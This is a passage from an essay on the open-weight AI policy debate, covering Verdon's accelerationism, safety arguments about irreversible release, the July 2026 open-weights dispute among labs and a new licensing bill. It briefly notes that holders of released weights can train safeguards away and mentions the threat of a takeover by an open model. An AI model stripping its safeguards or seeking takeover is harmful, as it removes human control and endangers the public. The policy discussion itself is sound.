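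Some people who share Jacks's policies go much further. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the chip company Extropic, introduced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. The movement holds that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible. In a February 2024 conversation on X, transcribed as AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, Verdon argued that nobody will ever be able to prove a complicated AI system safe. He said that people cannot reverse-engineer one another's brains either, and that corporations are already more capable than any individual, yet trade and competition keep them roughly in line. He also argued that a central authority promising safety would have nobody to keep it in check.

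Verdon therefore wants widespread access to computing power, no register of AI chips and the freedom to share open models. He fears that governments and large companies will use powerful AI to steer people who have none of their own. He also considers safety research more dangerous than the free market, because it involves looking for harmful technologies. The comparison with corporations is weaker than it looks, because a corporation needs employees and customers, and courts can punish the people who run it. An AI system that didn't need human help would be much harder to discipline through trade.

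Jacks's support for open models and decentralised computing overlaps with this programme, and Verdon also signed the veto letter, as number 21, but neither fact makes Jacks a member of the movement. A person can want open models and decentralised computing without believing that faster is always better. The letter's signatories also included Zachary Kallenborn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who wrote that AI risks "are worth worry" and that the bill's scope was too broad. In *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*, Liron Shapira (2025), who thinks AI is very likely to doom humanity, describes his September 2023 debate on X with several prominent accelerationists. He names Verdon's pseudonym and another, Bayeslord, but not Jacks.

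### Models that nobody can recall

Safety commentators have mostly answered the advocates of open AI as a group, not Jacks himself. Their main argument is that release is irreversible. If Anthropic discovers that its online model can help someone make a weapon, it can change the model or withdraw it. A developer that has published the weights cannot change or withdraw the copies, and anyone who has one can train the safeguards away. Connor Leahy led EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open models, before founding a company to work privately on AI alignment. He warned on Clearer Thinking that openly released systems running on hobbyists' machines have no off switch.

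A more sympathetic version appears in *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It begins with a strong presumption in favour of open source, which has driven decades of technical progress and helped researchers study the inner workings of models. The worry is that AI will speed up the invention of weapons more than the invention of defences. Engineers may be able to strengthen computer networks, but human bodies will remain about as vulnerable to a new pathogen as they are now. The thread argues for keeping open models a year or two behind the frontier to give defenders time to prepare. Developers have not kept to this delay, and the best open-weight models now trail the best public closed ones by a matter of months.

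*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, takes a neutral position on open-weight AI and sees no point in spending political effort on a ban. It argues that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so hobbyists are not undoing a solution that the big companies have found. If the companies do find one, it argues, their lead of about six months should limit the threat of a takeover by an open model. If Jacks is right that open AI will overtake the closed laboratories, that lead will disappear and the safety case against open release will become stronger.

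One argument for releasing models is that outsiders can study them. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Newsom that open models are essential to AI research, including research on safety. Someone with the weights can examine what happens inside a model, while a customer of a closed service mostly sees its answers. David Siegel, the hedge-fund founder quoted earlier, wrote in Fortune that almost no one learns from a locked-down system, and asked how the next generation would learn if every leading system were hidden. A delay in release would hurt researchers, but much less than it would hurt a startup competing with OpenAI, because researchers could still learn a great deal from a year-old model.

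The other part of the case is that secrecy concentrates power, and OpenAI's history is useful to both sides. In an early email, reproduced by Willison (2024), its co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that publishing everything could help "someone unscrupulous" with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. OpenAI had no product to protect at the time, which counts against the idea that laboratories invented the danger to protect their sales. But Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", and outsiders had no way of knowing how much of OpenAI's early openness served that purpose rather than principle.

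### The open-weights dispute of 2026

The argument became national in July 2026, after China's Kimi K3 showed that an open-weight model could compete with the best closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both laboratories were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight AI. Axios noted that they stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of such models, and that critics included David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a letter supporting open weights. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The theme of that week's public letters was "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" (Willison, 2026), which suggests that China was a major concern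 for the signatories.

Within a few days, OpenAI both warned about open-weight models and endorsed them. The positions are compatible if it objects only to the most powerful releases, but they also suit a company that sells closed models and doesn't want to look hostile to open ones. Every side has money at stake. Cheap open models could take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Ma (2026) adds that they could reduce demand for chips, which makes Nvidia's support less obviously self-serving. OSS Capital's stakes in open AI give Jacks as direct an interest in light regulation as Anthropic has in rules that slow its free competitors. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show that either is wrong about the danger.

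In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi thinks such interests have obscured the more basic problem of who will pay for the hardware and electricity needed for training. If open developers train on the output of closed models, as some closed laboratories allege, they rely on research their competitors paid for. A law that exempted open releases would not solve this funding problem.

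The dispute over SB 1047 is recurring with a new bill. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the bill, whose full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. According to the first analysis he saw, the bill would not kill open source, but the regulator could later change the thresholds. SB 1047 partly guarded against this, because the state agency could have changed the computing threshold for covered models but could not have removed the $100 million minimum.
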